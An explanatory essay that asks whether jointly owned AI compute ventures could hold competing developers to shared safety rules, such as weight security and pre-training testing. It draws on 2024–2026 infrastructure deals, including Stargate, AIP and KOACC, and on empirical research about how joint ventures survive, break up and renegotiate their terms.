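# Can AI Compute Ventures Owned by Several Firms Hold Competitors to Shared Safety Rules?

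## What a jointly owned compute venture is and how its safety rules could fail

A joint venture is a business that two or more independent firms own and govern together for a limited purpose. Oil companies drill wells this way, chip makers share factories, and banks around the world jointly own a payment-messaging network. In artificial intelligence, the expensive resource to share is compute, meaning the data centres and specialised chips that developers use to train their models and run them for users. A compute venture is a joint venture that owns or controls compute. If competing AI developers came to depend on the same venture for compute, it might be able to hold them all to the same safety rules and stop any one of them from dropping the rules to get ahead. It is unclear whether such rules would last. Joint ventures between competitors have a reputation for breaking up, and a rule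 can also lapse while the business carries on.

Firms own compute ventures jointly to split the cost. Ankura's *The JV Advantage in AI Infrastructure* (2026), a consultancy's paper, estimates that a campus combining power supply and computing often requires $2–8 billion in capital, and argues that even very rich companies would rather not own such assets outright. That is a small sum for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale.

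Large compute financing deals already tie rivals together. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one build-out for Anthropic that involves roughly $35 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) and a further $15.2 billion in loans for the buildings. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, conditionally supports much of the chip debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Google, which competes with Anthropic, gives conditional support on the building side in case Fluidstack, which supplies the data centres, stops paying.

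The same scarcity is the basis for hoping that shared rules could work. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed four institutions for governing frontier AI and treated access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining any of them. All four involve governments, and they range from national regulation, with advance approvals and reports on data centre use, to a US-led public-private partnership that would carry out frontier training runs. A compute venture would use the same incentive in a private contract, by requiring firms that want the chips to accept the rules. There is also reason to think that developers could agree on something firm among themselves. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), direct relationships between developers can include binding commitments and joint testing,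 whereas the information-sharing they do through their industry forum is voluntary.

### What a shared safety rule could require

A shared safety rule is a safety or security obligation that binds every partner as a condition of ownership or use. In a compute venture, the obvious candidate is a rule protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the rule might require encrypted storage, a cap on how much data can leave the building, and two people's approval for any export. Another rule might require a partner to test its latest model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, before the venture releases chips for a training run above an agreed size. Partners might have to report thefts, break-ins and unexpected model behaviour to one another within a fixed number of days. The venture might also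 have the right to suspend capacity, cutting a partner off from the machines until it complies.

These rules burden competitors in different ways. The operator (the partner or separate company that runs the shared facility day to day) can check locks and data flows without learning much about anyone's research. A test before training is more awkward, because rivals learn from its results how good the next model will be. Incident reports embarrass whoever files them. Suspension harms the offender most, and owners that don't run the facility would have to trust that nobody suspends a firm's access for commercial reasons.

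### Who owns the machines in December 2026

News reports use "partnership" and "joint venture" for arrangements that put different parties in charge. Rival developers may own a facility together, investors may own it and lease it to one AI firm, or a developer may rent machines from a competitor.

No two rival frontier developers are publicly known to own a compute facility together. The closest large-scale example is the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock, the infrastructure investor Global Infrastructure Partners (now part of BlackRock) and the Abu Dhabi technology investor MGX started it in September 2024. In March 2025, BlackRock (2025) and the other founders announced that the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company xAI would join. The partners wanted to raise $30 billion of equity, which would support up to $100 billion of investment with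 debt included. Their first purchase closed on 21 July 2026, when AIP, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners acquired Aligned Data Centers (2026), a data center developer with 51 campuses and an enterprise value of about $40 billion.

Microsoft and xAI both build AI models, but they may not own Aligned together. *AIP consortium completes acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (Shih, 2026) did not include xAI when it listed the consortium's members in August 2026, and whether xAI owns any part of Aligned is unconfirmed. Aligned's existing managers remain in charge, with what the company calls "operational independence". It is also unclear what the members get for their money. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft- and Nvidia-backed AI consortium buys Aligned Data Centers for $40B* (2025) described the deal as a way to secure computing capacity for them, while BlackRock's announcement refers to working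 with partners "on a non-exclusive basis". If an owner has no machines reserved for it, the venture has nothing to suspend when that owner breaks a safety rule.

South Korea has a closer match in form, though a much smaller one. Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms firm KT and others own the Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC) jointly with the state, and several of these firms compete in AI services at home. KOACC broke ground in August 2026 and has a confirmed power supply of 40 megawatts, according to *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026). The ministry in charge and the consortium signed a shareholders' agreement in May, and the equity consists of 116 billion won of public money and 284 billion won of private money, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. Breeze in Flow's *The state is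 paying for AI* reports that Samsung SDS holds 30 percent and the public sector 29 percent, and that the government dropped its original plan to keep a 51 percent majority after two failed tenders. KOACC shows that rivals can own compute together, at least where a government organizes the venture and the machines serve a whole country's firms and universities, but it is not evidence that global frontier developers would do the same.

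Those developers have chosen to be tenants. In August 2026 Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves, announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centres, operate them and lease them to Anthropic on long contracts. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus (Macquarie, 2026). Anthropic is the anchor tenant, the main customer whose lease makes a building worth financing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, concluded that Anthropic will neither own nor fund the sites. Macquarie's announcement is a little less definite. The two investors will supply "the majority of the equity for each project", which leaves open where the rest will come from. The partners have disclosed no sites, sums or dates.

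OpenAI has taken a similar route in Ohio. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports a ten-year lease on a site that SB Energy, a company of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own. The site will have 10 gigawatts of power, 250 times KOACC's supply. OpenAI's earlier Stargate venture was meant to own its data centres, until the partners fell out over control of them. Other deals are legally called joint ventures but pair one technology company with one investor. Google has such a venture with the investment firm Blackstone, which will reportedly hold the majority, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Blackstone launch AI infrastructure joint venture* (2026). Technology Magazine's *Why Meta’s Hyperion Stake Reflects a New AI Strategy* reports that funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana,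 while Meta oversees construction and daily operations.

None of these deals includes a second AI developer that a shared rule could bind. A landlord could still write security terms into the lease, but Theseus's owners want the rent, which they would put at risk by suspending their only large tenant.

The remaining arrangement is the compute lease, in which one firm rents computing capacity from another without owning any of it. Rivals do sign these leases with each other. Musk's SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Alderson (2026) describes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported talks on another such lease. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns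 investors in its prospectus that these suppliers compete with it, could put their own computing needs first, and may learn things about its business that give them an advantage over it.

All three also hold shares in Anthropic, but those shares probably don't let them govern jointly. The holders of Anthropic's Class N shares are mainly "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and those shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

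Anthropic has committed far more money to renting than it has recently spent on owning. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

None of these ventures has published a safety rule that binds its partners, though a private clause may exist. The announcements of AIP, the Aligned purchase, Theseus and KOACC cover money, power, jobs and, in KOACC's case, discounts for small firms. Several partners have their own safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites frameworks from Microsoft, an AIP member, and Naver Cloud, a KOACC shareholder. But each company can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone. Evidence on how a common rule fares among competitors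 comes mostly from older ventures in other industries.

### Vetoes, exits, hold-up and unequal partners

Suppose two rival developers, North and South, each own half of a campus that North operates. Their founding agreement sets a security standard for model weights and requires outside testers to examine a partner's latest model before that partner starts a large training run.

A veto right is a partner's power to block a decision that the others want. If thieves find a way round the campus's defences, South can refuse to approve a costly upgrade, leaving the outdated standard in place. If North later wants to drop the outside tests to catch up with a competitor, South can block that too. A veto preserves the rules the partners first wrote down, so it suits a rule about testing better than one that has to change as attackers find new methods. Many agreements also include a deadlock clause,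 which sets out what happens when equal partners cannot agree. If that clause makes one partner buy the other out, a dispute over a single test could end the venture.

An exit option is a partner's right to leave, sell its stake or end the contract on stated terms. North could threaten to sell its stake unless South waives the tests for one urgent run. South could threaten to leave if North skips a test, and that threat would be stronger if the agreement made a rule-breaker buy out the departing partner at a high price. The effect of a sale on safety depends largely on who may buy the stake and whether the buyer is bound by the testing rule.

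Hold-up means using a partner's sunk investment to extract better terms after the deal is signed. A partner in a compute venture is exposed to it once it has spent its money, because buildings, power connections and software tuned to one kind of chip are hard to move or resell. Once South has nowhere else to train, North could refuse to repair South's half of the campus on time unless South accepts a looser security standard. The same dependence could also protect the safety rule, because a partner that cannot move its work has a strong reason to comply and avoid suspension. Outsiders may struggle to tell hold-up from enforcement, since North could pressure South for better terms and call it a safety measure.

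Developers already spend money to escape this position. Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across several cloud providers and chips from several makers. Forlini notes that this reduces its dependence on any one supplier. A developer that can shift its work elsewhere is safer from hold-up, but threatening to suspend it would also be less effective.

Partner asymmetry is a lasting difference between partners in stake, skill, information, or dependence on the venture. North operates the machines and sees every job on them, so it could train an untested model and leave the run out of its monthly report to South. But if North's weights are worth far more than South's, North stands to lose more from a theft and may pay for strong security that also covers South. The size of a partner's stake is a poor guide to how much it knows about the venture. At Hyperion, the investors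 own four-fifths of the campus, but Meta, which owns the remaining fifth, runs it.

### When the venture and its rule part ways

Scholars have measured how features like these relate to the break-up of joint ventures, but a venture and its safety rules can survive separately. Venture survival means the jointly owned business continues under its original partners. Rule survival means a shared safety rule is still in force, checked and obeyed, whatever happens to the venture.

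A venture can easily outlast its safety rule. North and South might stay partners for twenty years but agree in the third year to waive the tests for a run they both want. They might keep the tests on paper but stop paying the testers. Commercial success could also weaken the rule, because the more each partner earns from the campus, the more a suspension would cost everyone and the less likely anyone is to order one. A statistician who counted only break-ups as failures would still record the venture as a success throughout.

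A rule can also remain in force after its venture ends. South might sell its half to North on terms that keep the tests mandatory at the site, or a regulator might already have copied the rule into law. In some cases the break-up itself suggests that the rule had an effect, as when South leaves because North refuses testing and then requires the same tests in its next partnership.

The sale of Aligned shows why it matters where partners write down a rule. In July 2026, ownership passed entirely from funds managed by Macquarie to AIP and its co-investors, but the chief executive, management team and headquarters stayed the same. A security standard in the managers' operating procedures or in customer contracts could have survived the sale unchanged, but if it existed only in an agreement among the old shareholders, nobody would have been left to enforce it.

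## What research on joint ventures says about vetoes, exit, hold-up and unequal partners

Most statistical research on joint ventures measures how long they last. Researchers typically follow a set of ventures, record when each one ends, and estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance that a venture that has survived so far will end in a given period. They can then check whether the hazard rate is higher when, say, the partners compete with each other. The results are correlations. Firms choose partners and write contracts with some idea of how much trouble to expect, so a clause common in ventures that break up may be a response to distrust rather than the cause of the break-up.

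### Whether rivals make worse partners

Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, studied joint ventures in the electronics industry and found that a venture was significantly less likely to survive if its partners competed outside it. The failure rate rose to a peak in the middle of a venture's life and then fell. A few early years without trouble are therefore weak evidence that a venture is stable.

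Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, found what looks like the opposite. They surveyed Spanish firms about ventures that the business press had reported between 1986 and 1992, and asked whether each firm still held its stake in February 2002. In 54 of the 82 usable cases, the firm had sold its stake, dissolved the venture or bought out the other partners. Each additional partner raised the hazard of withdrawal by about 6 percent when the partners did not all come from the same industry, but lowered it by about 7.5 percent when they did. They suggest that competitors can pool similar resources to reach a scale that none of them could reach alone, and that the more partners there are, the harder it is for one to leave and rebuild the same thing.

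The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the Spanish data, competitors were still more likely than other firms to give up their stakes when a venture had fewer than four partners, which agrees with Park and Russo for the ordinary two-partner venture. The benefit of having more partners cancelled out the rivalry only in ventures with four or more. Park and Russo also separated failures from cases in which one partner acquired the venture, whereas Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal treated both as withdrawals. The Spanish sample, 82 answers to 609 questionnaires, is also small for a model with about a dozen variables.

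In the Spanish ventures, the stabilising effect of extra partners depended on what the partners did together. In ventures that also handled marketing, each extra competitor lowered the hazard by about 25 percent. In ventures between competitors that did no marketing, the number of partners made no detectable difference. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal reason that joint selling brings the partners' conflicts inside the venture, where they can settle them. AI developers that shared a campus would presumably go on selling their models separately, so adding members might not make their venture more stable. The richest developers can also get computing capacity without one another, as Anthropic's leases suggest, so they have less need of the shared scale that kept the Spanish ventures together. Smaller firms, like the owners of South Korea's KOACC, may depend on it more.

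Evidence from China is closer to the pessimistic view. Konara, Stone and Mohr (2020), in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, examined 459 ventures between foreign and Chinese firms, announced between 1985 and 2010. The foreign partner had divested (sold or closed its share) in 62 ventures and bought out its partners in 48. When the partners worked in the same sector, the foreign firm was about 1.9 times as likely to divest in any given year, a result on the edge of statistical significance. It was also about eight times as likely to buy out its partners, but this estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 45. Working in the same sector is a loose measure of rivalry, but the Spanish study used the same kind of measure.

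### Incomplete contracts, hold-up and the mutual veto

The standard economic account of hold-up starts from incomplete contracts. Partners cannot foresee everything that will matter to them, and a court often cannot tell whether an event they did foresee has happened. North and South, the two imaginary developers with a shared campus, could write today's encryption standard into their contract, but they could not specify what each must do about a method of theft that nobody has invented yet.

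*Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (Gattai and Natale, 2014) sets out the model that the economists Grossman, Hart and Moore built on this idea. In the model, the partners first agree on who will control the assets. Each then decides separately how much to invest in making the venture more valuable. They bargain over the gains only after investing.

Suppose South can spend $10 million adapting its software to the campus, and that this would add $16 million to the two firms' joint earnings. The model assumes that each firm gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra gain from making one. If the adapted software is useless without North's consent, South gets $8 million of the $16 million and loses $2 million on the investment. South therefore doesn't invest, even though the investment would have left the two firms $6 million better off together.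 South's expectation of this bargaining is enough to deter it, even if North never makes a threat.

More generally, if an investment is worth V inside the venture and W to the investor when talks fail, the investor receives

W + ½(V − W) = ½V + ½W.

Ownership matters because it changes W. If South owned the whole campus, it could run its software without North, and its W might be $12 million. South would then receive $14 million and would invest. But North, owning nothing, would have a lower W and less reason to invest. In the model, control should therefore go to the partner whose investment matters most.

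In this theory, joint control gives each partner a veto over the other's use of the assets, so neither can use them if the talks fail. W is then as low as it can be for both partners, and both invest too little. In the basic model, a joint venture is always worse than ownership by one firm.

Mutual vetoes may therefore discourage partners who share a safety rule from paying for any protection that the contract left out. South might hesitate to fund a new defence built into the campus, because North could use the next round of bargaining to take half its value. South would have less reason to hold back on security work it could take elsewhere, such as training its own staff. But the model's partners invest to increase a surplus that they later divide, and a developer whose own weights are at risk may pay for protection however the other gains are divided.

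Firms often form joint ventures, including around 3,000 in 2013, even though the basic model implies that they shouldn't. Gattai and Natale surveyed 24 papers that try to explain why firms form them, generally by dropping one of the model's assumptions at a time. In all 24, joint control can be the best arrangement. Two of the model's assumptions fit a compute venture badly. The first is that partners invest only once. Chips need replacing every few years, so a partner that exploits the other this year can expect it to contribute less money next time. The second is that partners cannot hold options to buy or sell control, but partners in real ventures often hold them.

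### Clauses that restrain a controlling partner

Mantecon, Song and Luo (2016), in *The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures*, examined the board membership and contracts of 109 ventures. The partners had equal board votes in 66 percent of them, and one partner had control in the rest.

They concentrated on two kinds of clause. A supermajority clause requires more than a simple majority for certain decisions, so a minority partner can block them. An option clause lets a partner buy or sell a stake on stated conditions, and a right to sell is an exit option. Both clauses were more common when one partner controlled the board. That makes sense if firms accept a minority position only when the contract protects them from being exploited after they hand over their assets. Minority partners were also more likely to buy a block of shares in the controlling partner, which gave them another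 way to monitor it.

Ventures controlled by one partner performed better than ventures with split boards, but only when their contracts contained these option clauses. The clauses were not associated with the same improvement in ventures with equally split boards. Mantecon and colleagues suggest that partners with equal votes can already veto what they dislike, so they may add such clauses mainly to make separation easier when they doubt that the venture will work. If so, an option clause could reflect partners' confidence in some ventures and their pessimism about others.

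This is mildly encouraging for a compute venture in which one firm runs the campus and the others can veto a short list of decisions, including any change to the safety rule. The operator could then buy chips and schedule jobs without the others' permission. However, the sample is not random and consists of large ventures. Performance here also means financial returns, which might be higher because nobody makes the venture stop for tests.

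Vetoes in real contracts can also cover much more than a short list of decisions. Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, quotes an agreement between SICPA Industries and Flex Products under which neither company had to carry out any task that a joint committee had not approved unanimously. Under a similar clause, either owner of a shared campus could delay even an urgent repair.

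### Buying out a partner or walking away

A partner that wants to end a venture can buy out the others or give up its own stake. Konara and colleagues modeled the two routes separately and found that buyouts and divestments were mostly associated with different features. The table converts their estimates into changes in the yearly chance that the foreign partner takes each route, holding the other measured features constant.

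| Feature of the venture | Foreign partner buys out the others | Foreign partner divests |
|---|---|---|
| One additional partner | 50% more likely | No clear difference |
| Equal stakes | No clear difference | 50% more likely (borderline significance) |
| Foreign stake larger by 10 percentage points | 47% more likely | No clear difference |
| Foreign partner among the world's 500 largest firms | 3.2 times as likely | 46% less likely |

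When equal partners separated, the foreign firm tended to leave. Konara and colleagues connect this with earlier work on conflict in equally owned ventures, where neither side can overrule the other. In ventures with more partners, the foreign firm tended to take over. The researchers suggest that having many partners makes a venture risky to share but gives the foreign firm no reason to leave the country, so it keeps the business and removes the partners. This tendency weakened as ventures aged, perhaps because partners who have worked together for years trust each other more.

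Divestments and buyouts also differed in timing. Fourteen of the 62 divestments came in the venture's first year, when there were no buyouts. More than half of the buyouts came between the fourth and eighth years. The middle-aged peak that Park and Russo found may therefore hide several patterns, depending on how partners leave.

After a buyout, nobody inside the venture can veto a change to its safety rule, whereas after a sale to an outsider, a new owner takes the old one's place. Konara and colleagues did not know who had bought the stakes, so their data cannot show how often the new owner resembled the old one.

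They also saw each venture only from the foreign partner's side and had no measure of its performance. China is also an unusual setting, because the state shaped both the risks foreign firms faced and their reasons for taking local partners. They cite a study by Chung and Beamish (2012) in which ventures with more partners were less likely to end until their structure first changed, and more likely to end afterwards. If that holds more widely, a large group of AI developers might be quite stable until one of them persuaded the rest to reopen the ownership terms.

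### Renegotiation and the cost of heavy governance

Partners renegotiate their terms fairly often. Reuer and Ariño (2000), in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, surveyed Spanish firms about their alliances, which include purely contractual partnerships as well as joint ventures. Partners had renegotiated the original contract in a fifth of the alliances, even though the alliances were only about four years old on average. The main analysis covered 71 alliances, so it included only about 14 renegotiations.

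The firms scored how hard it would be to redeploy the people and facilities they had committed to the alliance. Renegotiation was more likely when this was difficult, as hold-up theory would predict. But Reuer and Ariño point out that a firm with a lot at stake also has more reason to pay for the lawyers and management time needed to repair a bad agreement. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and do not show whether the new terms were stricter or looser than the old ones.

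Renegotiation was less likely when the contract contained more safeguards. The survey listed eight, including regular written reports, prompt notice of any departure from the agreement, audits by outside accountants, limits on the use of confidential information, arbitration and provision for lawsuits. These are close to the safeguards one would want for a safety rule. The finding is the closest this research comes to evidence that enforcement clauses keep an agreement in place, but it may only show that careful firms write better contracts from the start.

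Renegotiation was also more likely after one partner had changed its strategy in a way that affected the alliance. Changes in the outside environment had no detectable effect, possibly because partners who expected them had written stronger safeguards. AI developers change strategy often. OpenAI, for instance, has moved from a venture meant to own its data centres to leasing them. Partners in a compute venture would probably ask to renegotiate a safety rule long before the data centres wore out.

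Sampson found that a firm worried about these problems can make a serious mistake by choosing the strongest governance it can get, with a separate company, a joint board and unanimous votes. She studied 464 research alliances in telecoms equipment that began between 1991 and 1993, and compared equity joint ventures, which create a jointly owned company, with pooling contracts, which do not. First she estimated which alliances were hard to govern by contract, based on features such as the number of partners, the breadth of the work and the strength of the legal systems involved. Then she counted the patents each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often.

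According to her model, firms that chose the wrong form for their alliance's difficulty would have produced about 61 or 62 percent more patents with the other form. (The paper's introduction gives an average of 138 percent, which appears to be the mean of four estimates ranging from 4 to 307 percent.) Almost all the loss came from too much governance. In alliances that were easy to govern, the model predicted a weighted count of 107 patents under a contract and only 26 under an equity joint venture. In difficult alliances, it predicted slightly more under a joint venture (113) than under a contract (109).

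Sampson suggests that bureaucracy slows decisions and discourages unusual ideas. Firms in equity joint ventures with more than two partners also produced about 79 percent fewer patents than firms in those with two, while the number of partners made no clear difference in alliances governed by contracts. This complicates the case for a large membership, because extra partners may keep one another in a venture but also make it less productive.

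Some caution is needed before applying this to compute. The patents belonged to the whole firm, not just to the alliance, and some of the joint ventures may have been pursuing slower projects whose results came after the four years. Running a data centre is also more routine than research. Still, the result suggests that partners might come to resent a safety rule if every use of the campus needs a joint committee's approval, because they may blame the rule for delays that the committee causes.

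### Unequal partners

Studies of partner asymmetry have mostly measured it by the size of each partner's stake, which is easy to observe. Dhanaraj and Beamish (2004), as summarised by Konara and colleagues, found that overseas subsidiaries had higher mortality rates when the foreign firm's stake was small than when it was large. A common explanation is that a firm with more money in a venture is more committed to it and less exposed to a partner's opportunism. In the Chinese data, however, a larger foreign stake was associated with more buyouts. Studies could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they count a buyout as the end of the venture or as the survival of the business.

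Ownership stakes may also be the wrong thing to measure. The same review describes Steensma and Lyles (2000), who found that unequal ownership did not affect the survival of ventures in Hungary, but unequal control over management made failure more likely. It also cites Meschi and colleagues (2017), who found that ventures in emerging economies were more likely to end when one partner was financially much stronger than the other. Survival was higher when the local partner held the largest stake.

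The Hungarian result is the most relevant to a campus like Hyperion, which a minority owner runs. Some contracts try to limit this kind of asymmetry by making managers less dependent on one parent. Sampson describes an agreement between the flexible-circuit maker Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory under which the venture itself appointed and paid the general manager. In another venture, Sumitomo Metal Industries needed the consent of both the venture's president and the employee to recall anyone it had sent. Clauses like these could help a security chief on a shared campus refuse an instruction from the partner that used to employ them.

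Pooling many studies does not settle how much control matters to a joint venture's performance. *Antecedents of international joint ventures' past, present and future* (Batra, Gupta and Dhir, 2021) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results, covering 97 samples and 52,268 observations. It found that the links between performance and differences in partner size, overlap in the markets where partners compete, and contracts were fairly consistent across studies, though consistent links can still be weak. The links with equity ownership, control, cooperation and conflict varied, which is a good reason to distrust any general claim that equal or majority ownership makes joint ventures work.

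### When the break-up was the plan

Much of this research treats the end of a venture as a failure, although one objection is that many ventures end because they have done their job. Park and Russo start from the premise that success is the exception. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* describes ventures as "unusually fragile" because the partners face conflict with each other as well as pressure from the market.

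A firm may enter a joint venture to learn whether a market is worth the investment, planning to buy the whole business if it is. Economists call this a real option, since the first stake works like the right to buy more later. The buyout then ends the venture as planned. In the Chinese data, foreign firms were more likely to buy out their partners when the country's political, economic and financial risks had declined. Other partners may end a venture because they have finished the project or found a better use for their money.

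Reuer, in *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance*, tested the idea on several hundred ventures. He distinguished nine kinds of ownership change and used an event study, which infers how investors judge news from how the share price moves around it. The end of a venture often reduced the parent firms' value, but increased it in some well-defined circumstances. Keeping a venture going can also be costly if the partners could do better elsewhere. So the objection is partly right. Some endings are planned successes, but many are real losses.

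Whether "most joint ventures fail" depends heavily on which endings count as failures. In the Spanish sample, 66 percent of the firms had ended their participation within about sixteen years, but only 29 percent of the ventures had been dissolved while the firm was still a partner. Most of the other endings were sales to a partner or an outsider. In China, 24 percent of the ventures had ended for the foreign partner, or 13.5 percent excluding buyouts. Neither of the lower figures is the true failure rate, because a firm can buy out a hopeless partner to rescue a bad investment, or dissolve a venture that has met its goals.

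The correction doesn't change the findings about rivalry much. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal reran their analysis without the cases where one original partner sold its stake to another, and their main results held.

### What nobody in these studies counted

The studies measured survival, financial returns, patents and contract renegotiation. None recorded whether partners obeyed a safety rule, and none of these measures is a good substitute. A venture may survive more easily if its partners agree to ignore a costly rule. Its returns can rise when they cut spending on security, at least until something goes wrong. Renegotiation is the closest measure, but Reuer and Ariño asked only whether the contract had changed, not whether the change concerned safety.

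A direct test would compare accidents, inspection results or breaches at jointly owned and solely owned sites, preferably with the same operator so that differences in skill did not distort the comparison. It would also have to track what happened to each rule after a partner left. Even then, recorded incidents could mislead, because joint owners who audit one another might find more violations than a single owner would, making the jointly owned site look worse.

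## Stargate and the dispute over who controls the data centres

Stargate stalled before it built anything, so a study that follows joint ventures from formation to break-up could easily miss it. On 21 January 2025 SoftBank and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the initial equity funders as SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, which had also co-founded AIP. The announcement gave no figure for power, but in a September progress report SoftBank (2025) and its partners described the January commitment as 10 gigawatts.

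SoftBank would have "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. Choosing a site is both a financial and an operational decision, and the announcement did not say who would make it, who would own the buildings, or who would decide how to fit them out. The partners were still finalising their "definitive agreements" at the time, and it is unclear whether they ever signed a full set for the joint company.

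### Quarrels over sites and buildings

Saleem's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim* summarises the Wall Street Journal's finding that, by July 2025, the venture had not closed a deal for a single data centre, and SoftBank and OpenAI had cut their joint plans for the year to one small facility in Ohio. The companies also disagreed about whether to build on sites linked to SB Energy, SoftBank's energy developer. SoftBank presumably stood to profit from those sites as a supplier as well as an owner, so OpenAI had some reason to doubt that they were the best available.

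SoftBank held the Stargate trademark, but OpenAI used the name for projects in Abilene and Denton, Texas, that did not involve SoftBank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that same week that the company expected to exceed the $500 billion commitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025).

OpenAI had also tried to build its own data centres. Its employees scouted sites for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, and executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate entity that would build the campuses and lease them back to OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers, so it took control*, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, this failed because OpenAI would have paid a large premium to borrow on its own. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy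 company, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

OpenAI therefore turned to Oracle. In July 2025 the two agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a deal worth more than $300 billion. They reportedly share any cost overruns and savings. Chen notes in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* that the deal gave OpenAI a say in the design of the facilities without having to pay their full cost.

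The clearest fight over ownership concerned a site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI wanted it to be the first data centre it built itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it outright. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son. Under the compromise, SB Energy owns the project and OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling, the power equipment and how the chips are grouped and connected. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it had signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease there. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

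Accounts differ on who will run the Milam County site. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, summarising the Financial Times, names OpenAI as the operator. Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises on SB Energy Investment* (2026) describes a lease under which SB Energy will "build and operate" the site. The firm worked on the deal as SoftBank's lawyers, so its version is probably the better guide to the contract. Who operates the site would matter for enforcing a security rule.

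### What the press and the companies mean by Stargate

In February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres. It cited three people involved, who regarded the venture as a "shelved idea", according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued since the previous summer over their responsibilities and the structure of the partnership. All three companies declined to comment. The Financial Times reported that spring that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture, and that the partners had fought for months over who would ultimately control the data centres.

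The companies give a much more positive account. In September 2025 they announced five new sites, which brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and its investment over three years to more than $400 billion. They expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of the year, ahead of schedule. OpenAI later described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy" and told reporters that its computing capacity had more than tripled in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*.

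Both accounts can be mostly true, because the press was writing about the jointly owned company, while OpenAI was counting capacity that anyone built for it under the Stargate name. At Abilene, the best example, Oracle and the developer Crusoe expanded the site quickly while the joint company built nothing. In January 2025 the founders had called Stargate "a new company", but by September it had become OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform".

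Even under the wider definition, OpenAI fell short of the September forecast. It had secured only about 7.5 of the 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Chen. It made up the difference with cloud deals, including some with Amazon and Google, which both develop competing models.

### The leases that replaced the venture

OpenAI gives reasons for renting that are unrelated to the dispute. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early 2026 that working with partners protects its balance sheet. Sachin Katti, who runs its infrastructure, said that construction follows a three-year cycle while OpenAI's needs change every three months.

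That flexibility has caused problems for some partners. OpenAI paused a British project, citing regulation and energy costs, although the UK's AI minister said only OpenAI's access to finance had changed. In Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took over a lease that OpenAI had been expected to sign, and OpenAI will rent capacity there from Microsoft. One person familiar with Microsoft's decision told the Financial Times that some partners felt misled.

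The largest of the two-party deals is in Ohio. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease at the PORTS-Pike campus, on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt data centre in which OpenAI will take 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, which counts power for computers but not for cooling and other overheads. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and OpenAI pays only for capacity that SB Energy has finished.

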